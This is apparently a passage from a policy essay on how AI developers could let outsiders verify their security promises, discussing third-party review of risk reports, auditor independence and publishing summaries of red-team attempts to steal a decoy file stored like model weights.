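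Among developers, Anthropic has come closest to letting outsiders check whether it keeps its promises. Its policy calls for regular risk reports, published with redactions and reviewed by outside experts. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, has had to approve the reviewers. This is better than a company assessing itself. But the reports cover every kind of catastrophic risk, and a reviewer can confirm that a report is well argued without trying to copy the model weights. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, though they will test whether a company follows its own framework, which may not require much.

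An auditor also needs to be independent in practice. A firm that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient, and only a few firms have the skills to assess defences against state attackers. Publishing the auditor's name, what it was allowed to see and who paid it would help readers decide how much to trust its findings.

A company could hire a red team to try to steal a harmless file stored under the same protection as its model weights, then publish a summary of the results. After fixing whatever the team finds, it could report how many attempts there were, what access the attackers started with and how far they got. The controls that Anthropic listed in 2024 included hiring outside teams to simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, but the list did not mention publishing the results. No developer seems to have published such a summary for the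 systems that hold its weights.

One test in which the attackers fail would not prove much. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, all five of five attempts would still fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and all ten of ten about 3% of the time. The test attackers also have to resemble the ones the company claims to stop, because the failure of a small team working for two weeks doesn't show that the company could stop a criminal syndicate with several months and $1 million. A summary that includes a few successful attacks, and what the company changed afterwards in general terms, would be more convincing than a perfect record.
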